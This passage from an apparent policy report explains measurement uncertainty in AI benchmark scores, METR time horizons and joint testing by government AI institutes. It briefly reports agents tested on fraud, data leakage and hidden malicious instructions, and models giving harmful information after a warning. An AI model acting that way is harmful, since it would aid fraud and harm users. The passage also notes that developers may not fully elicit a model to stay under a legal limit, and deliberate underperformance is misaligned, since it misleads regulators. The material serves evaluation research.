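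In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposed a clearinghouse for AI evaluations, which would collect information from many sources and pass it on in a usable form. One is needed because developers choose different tests and publish the results in incompatible formats, often without the settings a reader needs to interpret them. The reporting practices in AI 800-2 could serve as an entry form. If every entry gave the model version, prompt, token budget, number of attempts and uncertainty, researchers could see which differences in method change the scores most. A clearinghouse that accepted results without checking them would have the same weakness as NIST's catalogue, and it could not make two incompatible tests comparable.

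The main objection to going further is that early standardisation can entrench poor methods. Once a law names a test, laboratories buy equipment for it, developers prepare for it, and officials become reluctant to change it because old and new results would differ. NIST's zero draft avoids this problem by leaving out technical detail, but each laboratory then continues to use its own procedure, which makes it difficult to pool evidence linking scores to harm.

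The standardisation of glycated haemoglobin tests is a partial precedent for AI evaluation. Standardisers could start with an imperfect assay and link a better method to it later because laboratories could measure the same blood with both. AI laboratories could likewise run an old test and its replacement on the same models, but only while those models still fail some of the old tasks.

The danger also depends on what a government standardises. Rules for reporting a test are easy to change, and they are useful even if the test turns out to be poor. A named set of tasks with a legal limit is much harder to replace. Governments could therefore require full reporting and comparisons between laboratories now, and postpone fixed limits until a test has been shown to work. A 2026 NIST report outlines a way to judge whether an AI standard achieves its goals. Lawmakers could require such a review,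 with each test lapsing on a set date unless the review supports keeping it.

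## NIST AI 800-3: how uncertain a benchmark score is

A regulator who compares a score with a legal limit needs to know how far the score could be from the correct value. Metrologists work this out with an uncertainty budget, which lists the effects that could change a result and gives each one a standard uncertainty. If the effects are unrelated, they combine as

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …)

so a few large entries usually account for most of the total. NIST's AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmark scores from February 2026, deals with two entries, the choice of questions and chance in the model's answers. A full budget also has to cover the judge model, the prompt and the token budget.

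### A budget for one score

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Suppose that a law sets a limit of 80% on a test of this size and a model answers 78% of the questions correctly. The 198 questions stand for many others that the writers could have chosen. If they are a random sample, the standard uncertainty of a score p on n questions is

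u = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.78 × 0.22 / 198) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 points. The 95% range is about 6 points either way, from 72% to 84%, so the result can't show which side of the limit the model is on. To get within 1 point near 80%, at the usual multiple of two standard uncertainties, the laboratory would need 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01² = 6,400 questions. That is a lot of expert-level questions to write.

Part of the 2.9 points comes from chance, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The quantity p(1 − p), here 0.172, is the sum of the variance between questions and the average variance within a question. If the average within-question variance is 0.05, the choice of questions contributes 2.5 points and chance contributes 1.6. Ten runs per question would cut the contribution from chance to 0.5 points and leave the 2.5 points unchanged.

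The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of m that share a topic or passage, and the correlation within a group is ρ, the variance from the choice of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 33 groups of six and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5 and the contribution rises from 2.5 to 3.0 points.

Multiple-choice tests need no judge model, but many other tests do. If a judge accepts one wrong answer in ten and never rejects a right one, a model whose true score is 78% will average about 80.2% and cross the limit. Random grading errors also bias the score. A judge that reversed 5% of its grades at random would lower the same score to 75.2%, because it would have more right answers to misjudge than wrong ones. The UK's AI Security Institute notes studies in which judge models favoured longer answers and answers from their own model family.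 Adding questions does not reduce these biases. The laboratory can instead have people regrade a sample and then correct the score. If they check 200 wrong answers and find that the judge accepted 20, the uncertainty left after correction is about 0.5 points. The Institute has also proposed statistical models that estimate the judge's reliability and the tested model's performance together.

Prompts can shift scores in the same systematic way. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) found that sensitivity to small changes in the input inflated or deflated accuracy estimates, even for GPT-4.1, then a leading model. Suppose a law does not specify the prompt or token budget, and reasonable choices move the score by up to 3 points either way. If every value in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty under the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* is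 3/√3, or about 1.7 points.

| Source | Standard uncertainty (points) | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions, in groups of six | 3.0 | More groups of questions |
| Chance in the answers, one run | 1.6 | More runs or more questions |
| Judge model, after correction | 0.5 | More human-graded answers |
| Prompt and token budget | 1.7 | Averaging over several choices, or fixing them by law |
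| Combined | 3.9 | |

The 95% range is now about 70% to 86%. With a guard band, a regulator who wanted to be 95% sure that a model was over the limit could act only on scores of 86.4% or more. Ten times as many questions would reduce the combined uncertainty only to 2.1 points, because the entries for the judge and the prompt would not change. A laboratory that used only the simple formula would report an uncertainty of 0.9 points for that larger test.

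### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is its performance on all similar questions. The average score is the usual estimate of both, but variation between questions adds uncertainty only to generalised accuracy, because the benchmark always has the same questions.

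If we ignore the groups, the judge and the prompt, the model that scored 78% with ten runs per question has a benchmark accuracy of 78% ± 1 point at 95% confidence, which is clearly under the limit. Its generalised accuracy, calculated from the same answers, is 78% ± 5 points, so it might be over the limit. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that two models may likewise differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

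A law could list the 198 questions and set a limit on benchmark accuracy, much as the Rockwell scale defines hardness by a procedure. That would make the measurement precise, but replacing even one leaked question would change the quantity being measured. If the law set a limit on generalised accuracy instead, a laboratory could replace questions and still measure the same quantity, as long as the new ones came from the same population. Lawmakers would usually want generalised accuracy, because the harm they fear would come from tasks outside the test, but they would have to accept its wider range of uncertainty.

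NIST compared ways of calculating these ranges on GPQA-Diamond. The common method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. It makes the range for benchmark accuracy much too wide because it counts variation between questions, which adds no uncertainty when the set of questions is fixed. The method is valid for generalised accuracy, and evaluators can narrow that range by running each question more times. A statistical model narrowed it further.

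### The mixed model

The statistical model is a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). Other fields have used such models for a long time, but AI evaluators seldom do. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk on the subject, accepts the large-sample formulas that Anthropic recommended in 2024 as correct, but argues that generalised linear models solve nearly all variations of the problem. A simple GLMM for benchmark answers is:

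Yᵢⱼᵣ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢⱼ)

ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aᵢ − dⱼ

dⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Y is 1 if AI model i answers question j correctly on run r, and 0 otherwise. The first line treats each answer as the toss of a weighted coin with probability p of success. The second converts p into log-odds, which can take any value, and sets them equal to the AI model's ability a minus the question's difficulty d. The abilities are fixed effects, which means the evaluator estimates a separate number for each AI model. The difficulties are random effects, which the third line treats as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This lets the evaluator generalise to questions outside the benchmark. "Mixed" refers to the combination of fixed and random effects.

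For example, suppose a model's ability and σ are both 1. The model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, 50% for one a standard deviation harder and 88% for one a standard deviation easier. Its generalised accuracy is the average chance over the whole bell curve of question difficulty, about 70%.

Defence testers try equipment on a few days, and results from the same day tend to resemble each other. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, a random effect for each day lets testers account for this and still generalise to other days. AI evaluators have the same problem with questions. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) tested language models on questions about research papers and used a random effect for each paper. It found no strong evidence that four of the models differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro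 Preview. A regulator should not take such a finding as proof that models are equal, because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

### Results for 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on the answers of 22 leading language models to three benchmarks. In the simulations, the researchers set the true accuracy themselves, so they could compare the estimates with it. This is similar to testing a breath analyser with gas of known strength, though it checks only the calculation and not the benchmark. When the assumptions suited the data, the mixed model gave estimates of generalised accuracy close to those of the simpler methods, with less uncertainty.

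The model also estimates the difficulty of every question. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 AI models than physics or biology questions. A version of the test with more chemistry would therefore give lower scores, so a law would have to specify the mix of subjects. Questions that their writers had labelled as hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level had nearly the same median difficulty for the AI models. A laboratory that replaced leaked questions with new ones carrying the same labels could therefore change the difficulty of the test without noticing.

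Variance decomposition divides the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. NIST applied it to two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether logical statements are valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each Formal Fallacies question, but their results varied more between table questions. Extra runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more for Formal Fallacies, while extra questions would help more for the table problems. NIST also used the method to examine differences between languages on Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual benchmark.

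If a judge model raised every score by the same amount, neither part of the variance would show it. The mixed model covers the first two rows of the budget above, and a laboratory has to investigate the other rows separately.

### When the assumptions fail

The mixed model treats the questions as a random sample from the population of interest. Benchmark writers rarely choose questions at random, and nobody has a complete list of possible questions to sample from. If the writers preferred questions that earlier AI models had answered wrongly, scores could understate how well an AI model would do on similar questions in general, and the whole range would be too low. An evaluator could not detect this from the benchmark's data alone.

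The simple form above also assumes that questions hard for one AI model are hard for all of them. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) tested a similar assumption on questions about teaching, caregiving and diet. Letting each AI model's relative strength vary between these subjects improved the statistical fit far more than chance could explain. When relative strengths vary like this, a single ability figure hides the differences, and the range from the simpler statistical model is unreliable.

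An evaluator who ignores how questions are grouped can underestimate the uncertainty in a score. In the budget above, the estimated uncertainty from the choice of questions would have been 2.5 points instead of 3.0. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) accounts for grouping by including random effects for nine subtests as well as for the 428 questions within them.

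The bell curve may also fit the question difficulties badly. For example, a benchmark might contain ordinary questions and a few that every capable model fails because the answer key is wrong. An evaluator can detect the poor fit by plotting the estimated difficulties. NIST counts such checks among the advantages of mixed models because they can expose faults in the benchmark. A regulator could require laboratories to publish these checks, along with the result from a simpler method. If the two results disagreed near the limit, the narrower range would be poor grounds for a decision.

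### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes ranges for a different kind of score. It times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes. METR's formula for the chance of success is

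p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h the model's horizon, and β a measure of how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Human time here takes the place of difficulty in the mixed model.

METR calculates a range by repeatedly drawing random groups of related tasks, then tasks within those groups, then attempts at each task, and refitting the curve after each draw. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein publicly stressed how noisy this estimate was.

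The range is wide because the tasks were almost too easy to measure Opus 4.6. A task gives the most information about the horizon when the model succeeds about half the time. If the model succeeds 97% of the time, each attempt gives roughly a ninth as much. METR's 228 tasks included few long ones and none over 30 hours, so there was little data on the task length at which the model's success rate fell below 50%. The upper end of the range is therefore 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is less than half the estimate.

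This problem can be hard to see in percentage scores. On 198 questions, the simple formula gives an uncertainty of 3.6 percentage points for a model that scores 50% and only 1.0 point for one that scores 98%. On the mixed model's log-odds scale, however, the uncertainty at 98% is about three and a half times larger than at 50%. As most new models come to score close to 100% on a test, their results will seem more precise even though the test is less able to distinguish between them.

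METR has struggled to add long tasks quickly enough. It enlarged its task set in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated. In May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November and noted in its title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that, with longer tasks in the set, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete work that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows from one working day to one working week in about eight months. A legal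 test based on horizons would need new tasks at least that often.

### How the analysis changes a horizon

The published ranges cover the choice of tasks but not every choice in the analysis. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake had reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that reasonable alternative curves lowered them by up to 35%. METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were better, because a few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve too flat and raised the estimate. If a law used horizons, lawmakers would have to specify the curve as well as the tasks, and decide what happens to earlier decisions when someone finds an error in the curve.

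The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that an expert supplied the time for 29% of tasks because METR had no valid measurement. METR found that even measured times often differed from its best estimate by a factor of two or three. Its rough correction for this noise lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR cautions against relying on the exact figure.

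*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in human task times in the calculation, which widened the ranges by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but it is less stable when the tasks change. METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 after enlarging its task set. Forecasters can use the trend even if every horizon is too long by the same factor, but that error would matter for a legal limit, which applies to the horizon itself.

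Equal steps on METR's scale may also represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated horizons for 26 AI models without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A small improvement could therefore take a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours required a much larger one. A 10-minute limit would have been a bad choice because models of almost equal ability could have had horizons well below and well above it.

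### Errors outside every statistical range

Poor elicitation makes a model seem less capable than it is. METR tries out tools and settings on a small set of tasks before the main test, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. This can raise a score, but evaluators can't know how much further a more skilled team would raise it. Repeating a badly prompted test makes the score more precise, but the score will still be too low. If a law concerns the most a model can do, a score is strong evidence that the model can do at least that much and weaker evidence that it can't do more.

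Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, usually has the opposite effect. Suppose a model would answer 73% of unseen questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 37 of the benchmark's 198 questions. If those 37 are of typical difficulty, it will score about 78%. A statistical mixed model might reveal the problem if the other AI models often got those 37 questions wrong. If all the AI models had trained on the same leaked questions, the questions would appear easy. Keller and colleagues list how to determine the overlap between training data and tests among the open problems in AI measurement.

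METR's results show how hard contamination is to identify. About 15% of its tasks are public. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. This could be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the ones responsible for most of the drop. Those tasks involve optimisation, and the model is good at optimisation in general. METR concluded that a few tasks had probably had a large effect on the estimate. A regulator with a limit at 10 hours would have had to choose between the two figures.

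Even a correct score may be a poor guide to performance outside the test. METR, whose tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, found that performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the group's standard for employees, even the two that led Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

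Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap and found that, at 80% success, horizons derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam converted scores from Epoch's index into horizons, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. The gap also depends on what the model is used for. An attacker does not need work that would satisfy an employer, so a low success rate on office work would not show that a model is harmless.

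## Joint tests by government institutes: do different laboratories get the same result?

If a laboratory's scoring program misreads some answers, repeating the test will not reveal the error, because every run contains it. A second laboratory testing the same model may get a different score, and the two can then look for the cause. Metrologists routinely make such comparisons. Government AI institutes have run three joint exercises since 2024, and the first shows most directly how far their scores can differ.

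### How metrologists compare laboratories

In an interlaboratory comparison, two or more laboratories test the same or similar items under conditions agreed in advance. This definition comes from ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2023), the final draft of a standard for organisations that check how well laboratories perform. A comparison can uncover problems with a method, the staff or the equipment, and can show whether the laboratories' stated uncertainties are realistic.

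National metrology institutes use comparisons to check that a kilogram in one country equals a kilogram in another. One institute, the pilot laboratory, finds a suitable object and circulates it among the participants. It then processes the data and writes a report for them to review. The process usually takes several years, according to the *Key Comparison Report Template* (2022) from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

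The organisers also need something to compare each result with. They may know the object's value beforehand, or they may calculate one from the participants' results. A calculated value shows only whether a laboratory agrees with the others, and they could all be wrong. Sometimes the organisers calculate no reference value and compare the results in pairs, as Possolo's *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2 — explanations* describes. Comparing pairs is the natural choice for AI institutes, because nobody knows a model's correct score in advance.

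For two results x₁ and x₂, the normalised error is

E_n = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

where U₁ and U₂ are the expanded uncertainties, each about twice the standard uncertainty and so covering about 95% of cases. The results agree if E_n is between −1 and 1, the criterion in Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network of analytical laboratories. Suppose two laboratories weigh the same object and their results differ by 4 mg, with expanded uncertainties of 3 mg and 4 mg. E_n is then 4/5, or 0.8, so they agree. This is the compatibility test from the first section with k set to 2, written as a ratio. In the licensing example, the scores of 72% and 67% give an E_n of 0.88 if each has a standard uncertainty of 2 points, and 1.77 if each has 1 point.

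A laboratory can easily get a small E_n by claiming a wide uncertainty. If it reported 72% ± 30 points, it would agree with almost every other laboratory, but its result would be useless for enforcing a limit of 70%.

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had released the model's weights, so each institute could run the same model. The Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), published the institutes' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes questions the text does not answer. The institutes knew that both benchmarks were probably too easy to separate strong models, but they wanted to practise testing together.

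| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results (%) | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after correction (%) | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, but Singapore at first counted nearly three times as many wrong answers. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to two causes unrelated to mathematical ability. One was output parsing, the step in which software extracts the final answer from the model's text. The other was the token limit, which can cut the model off before it reaches an answer.

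The correction brought Singapore within 0.2 points of the US. The UK remained 1.6 points below the US, possibly because it had used different examples. If a law had set a limit of 95%, the model would have been over it in two countries and under it in the third.

Agreement reached in this way is weaker evidence than agreement between unrevised results. A laboratory that looks for faults only when its score differs from the others will probably stop looking once the scores agree, and a fault common to all the laboratories will go unnoticed. The Network discussed preregistration, in which testers write down their methods before they start. A regulator could go further and have each laboratory submit its result before seeing the others. It could also require laboratories to publish, as Singapore did, the original figure beside any correction.

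On SQuAD 2.0, the institutes varied their prompts to see how much the scores would change. They scored answers by F1, which combines precision and recall to measure how closely the words of the model's answer match a reference answer. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples. Singapore gave basic instructions and four examples, and its score was 4.2 points higher. The US gave no examples, but it had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. Its score was 9.4 points above the UK's, though the test did not separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the instructions.

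### How far the UK and US results disagree

The Network did not explain its ± figures, which could be 95% ranges or single standard errors. Singapore gave none, so E_n is available only for the UK and the US:

| Benchmark | Difference (points) | E_n if ± is a 95% range | E_n if ± is one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.02 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 9.4 | 18.8 | 9.4 |

The second reading is more likely, because the simple formula from the previous section gives standard errors of 0.6 and 0.5 points for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the same as the published figures. On that reading, the GSM8K comparison is inconclusive, because rounding in the published scores could put E_n on either side of 1. The SQuAD 2.0 results disagree on both readings.

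The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent, but they are correlated because both institutes used the same questions. If the questions were unusually easy, both scores would be too high, and this shared error would cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The uncertainty of the difference is therefore smaller than the formula suggests. If the correlation were 0.5, E_n for GSM8K would be about 1.4 instead of 1.02. So a value above 1 still indicates disagreement, but the institutes may also disagree when the value is just below 1. They could avoid the problem by comparing their logs question by question and counting how often only one of them recorded a correct answer.

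Even perfect agreement on shared questions would concern only benchmark accuracy, not generalised accuracy.

The spread between the institutes' scores roughly indicates the uncertainty missing from their own figures. On SQuAD 2.0, the three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the published ± figures. This estimate is very uncertain because three deliberately different prompts are a poor sample, but it is larger than the 1.7 points of uncertainty attributed to the prompt and token budget in the previous section. On GSM8K, the standard deviation was 3.4 points at first and 0.9 after Singapore's correction.

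### The second exercise: languages and graders

The second exercise, reported in February 2025, had two parts. Singapore tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, and other members graded the answers in languages they knew. The UK tested one of the models on hacking tasks. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members agreed on the prompts and software for the hacking tests at the start, so they didn't have to reconcile different methods afterwards.

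Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. This was the closest the exercise came to an interlaboratory comparison, but most of the published analysis is about the languages and the graders.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge model and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rate, 18.9%, in Japanese. Often the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful information, and the judge model had accepted the answer.

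The Japanese results show how this biases a score. Out of 400 answers from one model, the judge accepted 359 and the human graders accepted 319, a difference of 10 percentage points. For the other model, the numbers were 389 and 370, a difference of about 5 points. The judge never rejected an answer that the human graders had accepted. Because its leniency differed between the two models, a regulator could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. The human graders could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them agree with it more often.

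Human graders are also an imperfect reference. Four Korean reviewers disagreed with one another on several answers, and some changed their minds when they graded an answer again. In one case, the English and French versions of an answer were similar, but only the French grader thought it was detailed enough to be harmful.

### The third exercise: judging what agents do

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents rather than models' answers. Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks once in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that their actions had no real-world effects. Two judge models and human annotators assessed whether each agent had behaved safely.

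The judges disagreed with the annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The full report of the same name, by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), gives ranges across languages of 15–36% for one judge and 23–41% for the other. The judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Annotators failed it for starting, while some judges passed it because it had not finished.

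An average disagreement rate can hide errors in opposite directions. The Japanese team compared one judge's verdicts on English tasks with those of the team's annotators. When the user's request was openly malicious, the judge passed one agent 66% of the time and the annotators 49%. When the request was harmless but the agent encountered a hidden malicious instruction, the judge passed it 26% of the time and the annotators 66%. The agent's overall score from this judge would therefore depend on the mix of tasks, even if its behaviour on each kind of task stayed the same.

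The report also contains an unplanned comparison of human graders, because Australia, Japan and Korea all checked Singapore's grades for the English runs. One group of 25 tasks involved harmless requests that an agent could handle unsafely. The Australian chapter reports a pass rate of 12% for one agent on these tasks, and the Japanese chapter reports 28% for what appears to be the same agent. The difference is only four tasks, and the teams may have treated technical failures differently. But Singapore had run the agent only once, so differences between runs cannot explain the gap.

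### The third exercise: changing the settings

The UK led a second part, on hacking. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, called E and F, on the 40 tasks of Cybench and the 79 tasks of Intercode. In each task, the agent has to solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. The three institutes first ran a common baseline with ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. They then changed one setting at a time.

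| Setting | What the institutes tried | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did much worse at high values; little effect on model F |
| Attempts per task | Up to 10 | Uncertainty fell up to about 5 attempts, then levelled off |
| Token limit | 2.5 and 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Prompt | Two added kinds of reasoning instruction | No significant effect |
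| Tools | Removing Python or Bash | No significant effect, but far more tokens used |

The documents contradict each other about which model was sensitive to temperature. The full report's statistical analysis and temperature chapter name model E, whose average Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. The report's closing list of findings and UK AISI's summary name model F. The detailed analysis is more credible because it includes the data and a plausible reason. Model F ran with two other settings that limit how random its output can be, so raising its temperature had less effect. Two laboratories could therefore use the same temperature and still get different scores if those other settings differed.

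Both models gained little from more than about 1 million tokens, but Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may need more. The settings can also interact. When the institutes removed the Python tool, the agents found ways to work without it, but model F used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode. Removing the tool looked harmless in this exercise, but it could have lowered the score under a tight token limit.

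Faults in the test environment were common. A keyword search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of them in 13% of model E's failed attempts and 40% of model F's. In one task, the agents could not download a file that was available through an ordinary web browser. In another, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

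These percentages overstate the effect of the faults, because a better agent could have solved the tasks in another way, but the faults could still affect a comparison between models. In the baseline runs for the prompt tests, model E solved about 68% of Intercode attempts and model F about 57%. If every failure with signs of a fault had been a success, the scores would have been about 72% and 74%, and model F would have scored higher. This is an extreme case, but it shows why a laboratory should check that every task works before it reports a score. Another laboratory with a different environment would have different faults, which would change its score.

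### Why this was not a round robin

In a round robin, every laboratory measures the same object and the organisers compare the results. In the hacking tests, the institutes shared a baseline but divided the variations among themselves. Suppose one institute tests high temperatures, another tests new prompts, and the first gets lower scores. The cause could be the temperature or the institute's computers, and the organisers can tell which only by comparing each institute's baseline scores. The report presents its results by model, benchmark and setting, not by institute.

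The division saved a great deal of work. With 119 tasks and ten attempts each, every setting required 1,190 attempts per model, and the total would have tripled if all three institutes had run every setting. The division also suited the exercise's purpose of learning which settings matter. Comparing laboratories would take less work than full repetition if each ran the baseline independently, reported its scores separately, and then ran its share of the variations.

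In the fraud and leakage tests, Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes graded the results. That can reveal disagreement between graders, but not errors in Singapore's prompts, tools or software.

### The Network's 2026 guidance

Some of the advice in the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would have prevented the pilot's difficulties. The guidance recommends that evaluators start with small runs, read transcripts of failures and unexpected results, and check for formatting errors. It also recommends keeping full logs, including the judge's, and recording the model version, the hosting company, the exact code version and all settings. Another laboratory could then repeat the test or find out why its own score differs.

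The guidance also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This can catch a badly hosted model, but it has the same drawback as the pilot's shared debugging. If evaluators look for faults mainly when they disagree with the developer, their scores will tend to move towards the developer's. A laboratory acting for a regulator should therefore check its set-up on a different model whose scores are already established, and not look at the developer's scores for the new model until it has finished testing.

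Under the guidance, laboratories may report uncertainty as standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. Each laboratory therefore has to state which it used, or readers will face the same ambiguity as in the pilot.

The document defines comparability as comparison across models, versions or points in time, and gives no procedure for comparing laboratories. It also leaves out agents, the building of new tests, attempts to break safeguards, expert assessments, how a model tends to behave, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) said the Network's next practices would focus particularly on agents.

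These exclusions are reasonable for a first document aimed at new evaluators, but a capability law would need much of what they leave out. Dangerous hacking usually requires an agent, and a regulator has to interpret a score before acting on it.

### Error or different questions

The UK and US scores on SQuAD 2.0 may both be correct. The UK measured the model's performance with basic instructions, and the US measured it after someone had worked on the prompt. If these are two measurands, a large E_n between them is no more a sign of error than the difference between a steel rod's lengths at 20 °C and 30 °C. The Network's members accept part of this argument. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, reports that they agree a test's purpose determines whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use.

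This explanation fits the SQuAD 2.0 results, where the institutes deliberately chose different prompts, but not Singapore's first GSM8K score or the misnamed file in Intercode, which were mistakes whatever the purpose of the test. When the cause of a gap is unclear, two laboratories can exchange prompts and settings. If each then reproduces the other's score, the gap came from their choice of conditions. Otherwise, at least one of them has an error to correct.

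The argument is also weaker when a law concerns the most a model can do. Both laboratories are then trying to measure the same thing, and the one with the lower score has probably not brought out the model's full ability. A developer that wants to stay under a limit has little reason to search for a better prompt, so its lower score would be poor evidence against a government laboratory's higher one.

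For such a law, a regulator could use the highest valid score from several laboratories. Chance would inflate that score slightly, by about 0.4 points on average if three laboratories had the same true score and independent standard errors of 0.5 points. A larger risk is that a laboratory fits its prompt to the test questions, so the regulator would have to require the separate tuning set that the Network recommends.

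If a law concerns ordinary use, lawmakers can specify the prompt, tools and token budget. Two laboratories that followed that specification would be measuring the same thing, so an E_n of 9 would mean that at least one of them had made a mistake or badly understated its uncertainty.

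## Models that change between tests

Two laboratories can follow the same specification, make no mistakes and still get incompatible scores if the model changes between their tests. Metrologists who circulate a weight among laboratories check it for drift, which is usually slow. A model served over the internet can change within hours under the same name.

### Different answers to the same prompt

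At temperature zero, a language model always picks the token it rates most probable, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. In practice it often doesn't, partly because of rounding. Computers keep only a few digits of each number in these calculations, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, gives an example in a 16-bit format, which has no room for decimals above 1,024:

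(1230 + 23.4) + 23.4 = 1276

1230 + (23.4 + 23.4) = 1277

If two tokens are almost equally probable, an error this small can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

Rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, because a chip that repeats a sum in the same order gets the same result. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues explained why the order changes on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The order of the additions behind one user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service. The calculation can be deterministic for a given batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, and still give a different result when the same request is processed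 in another batch.

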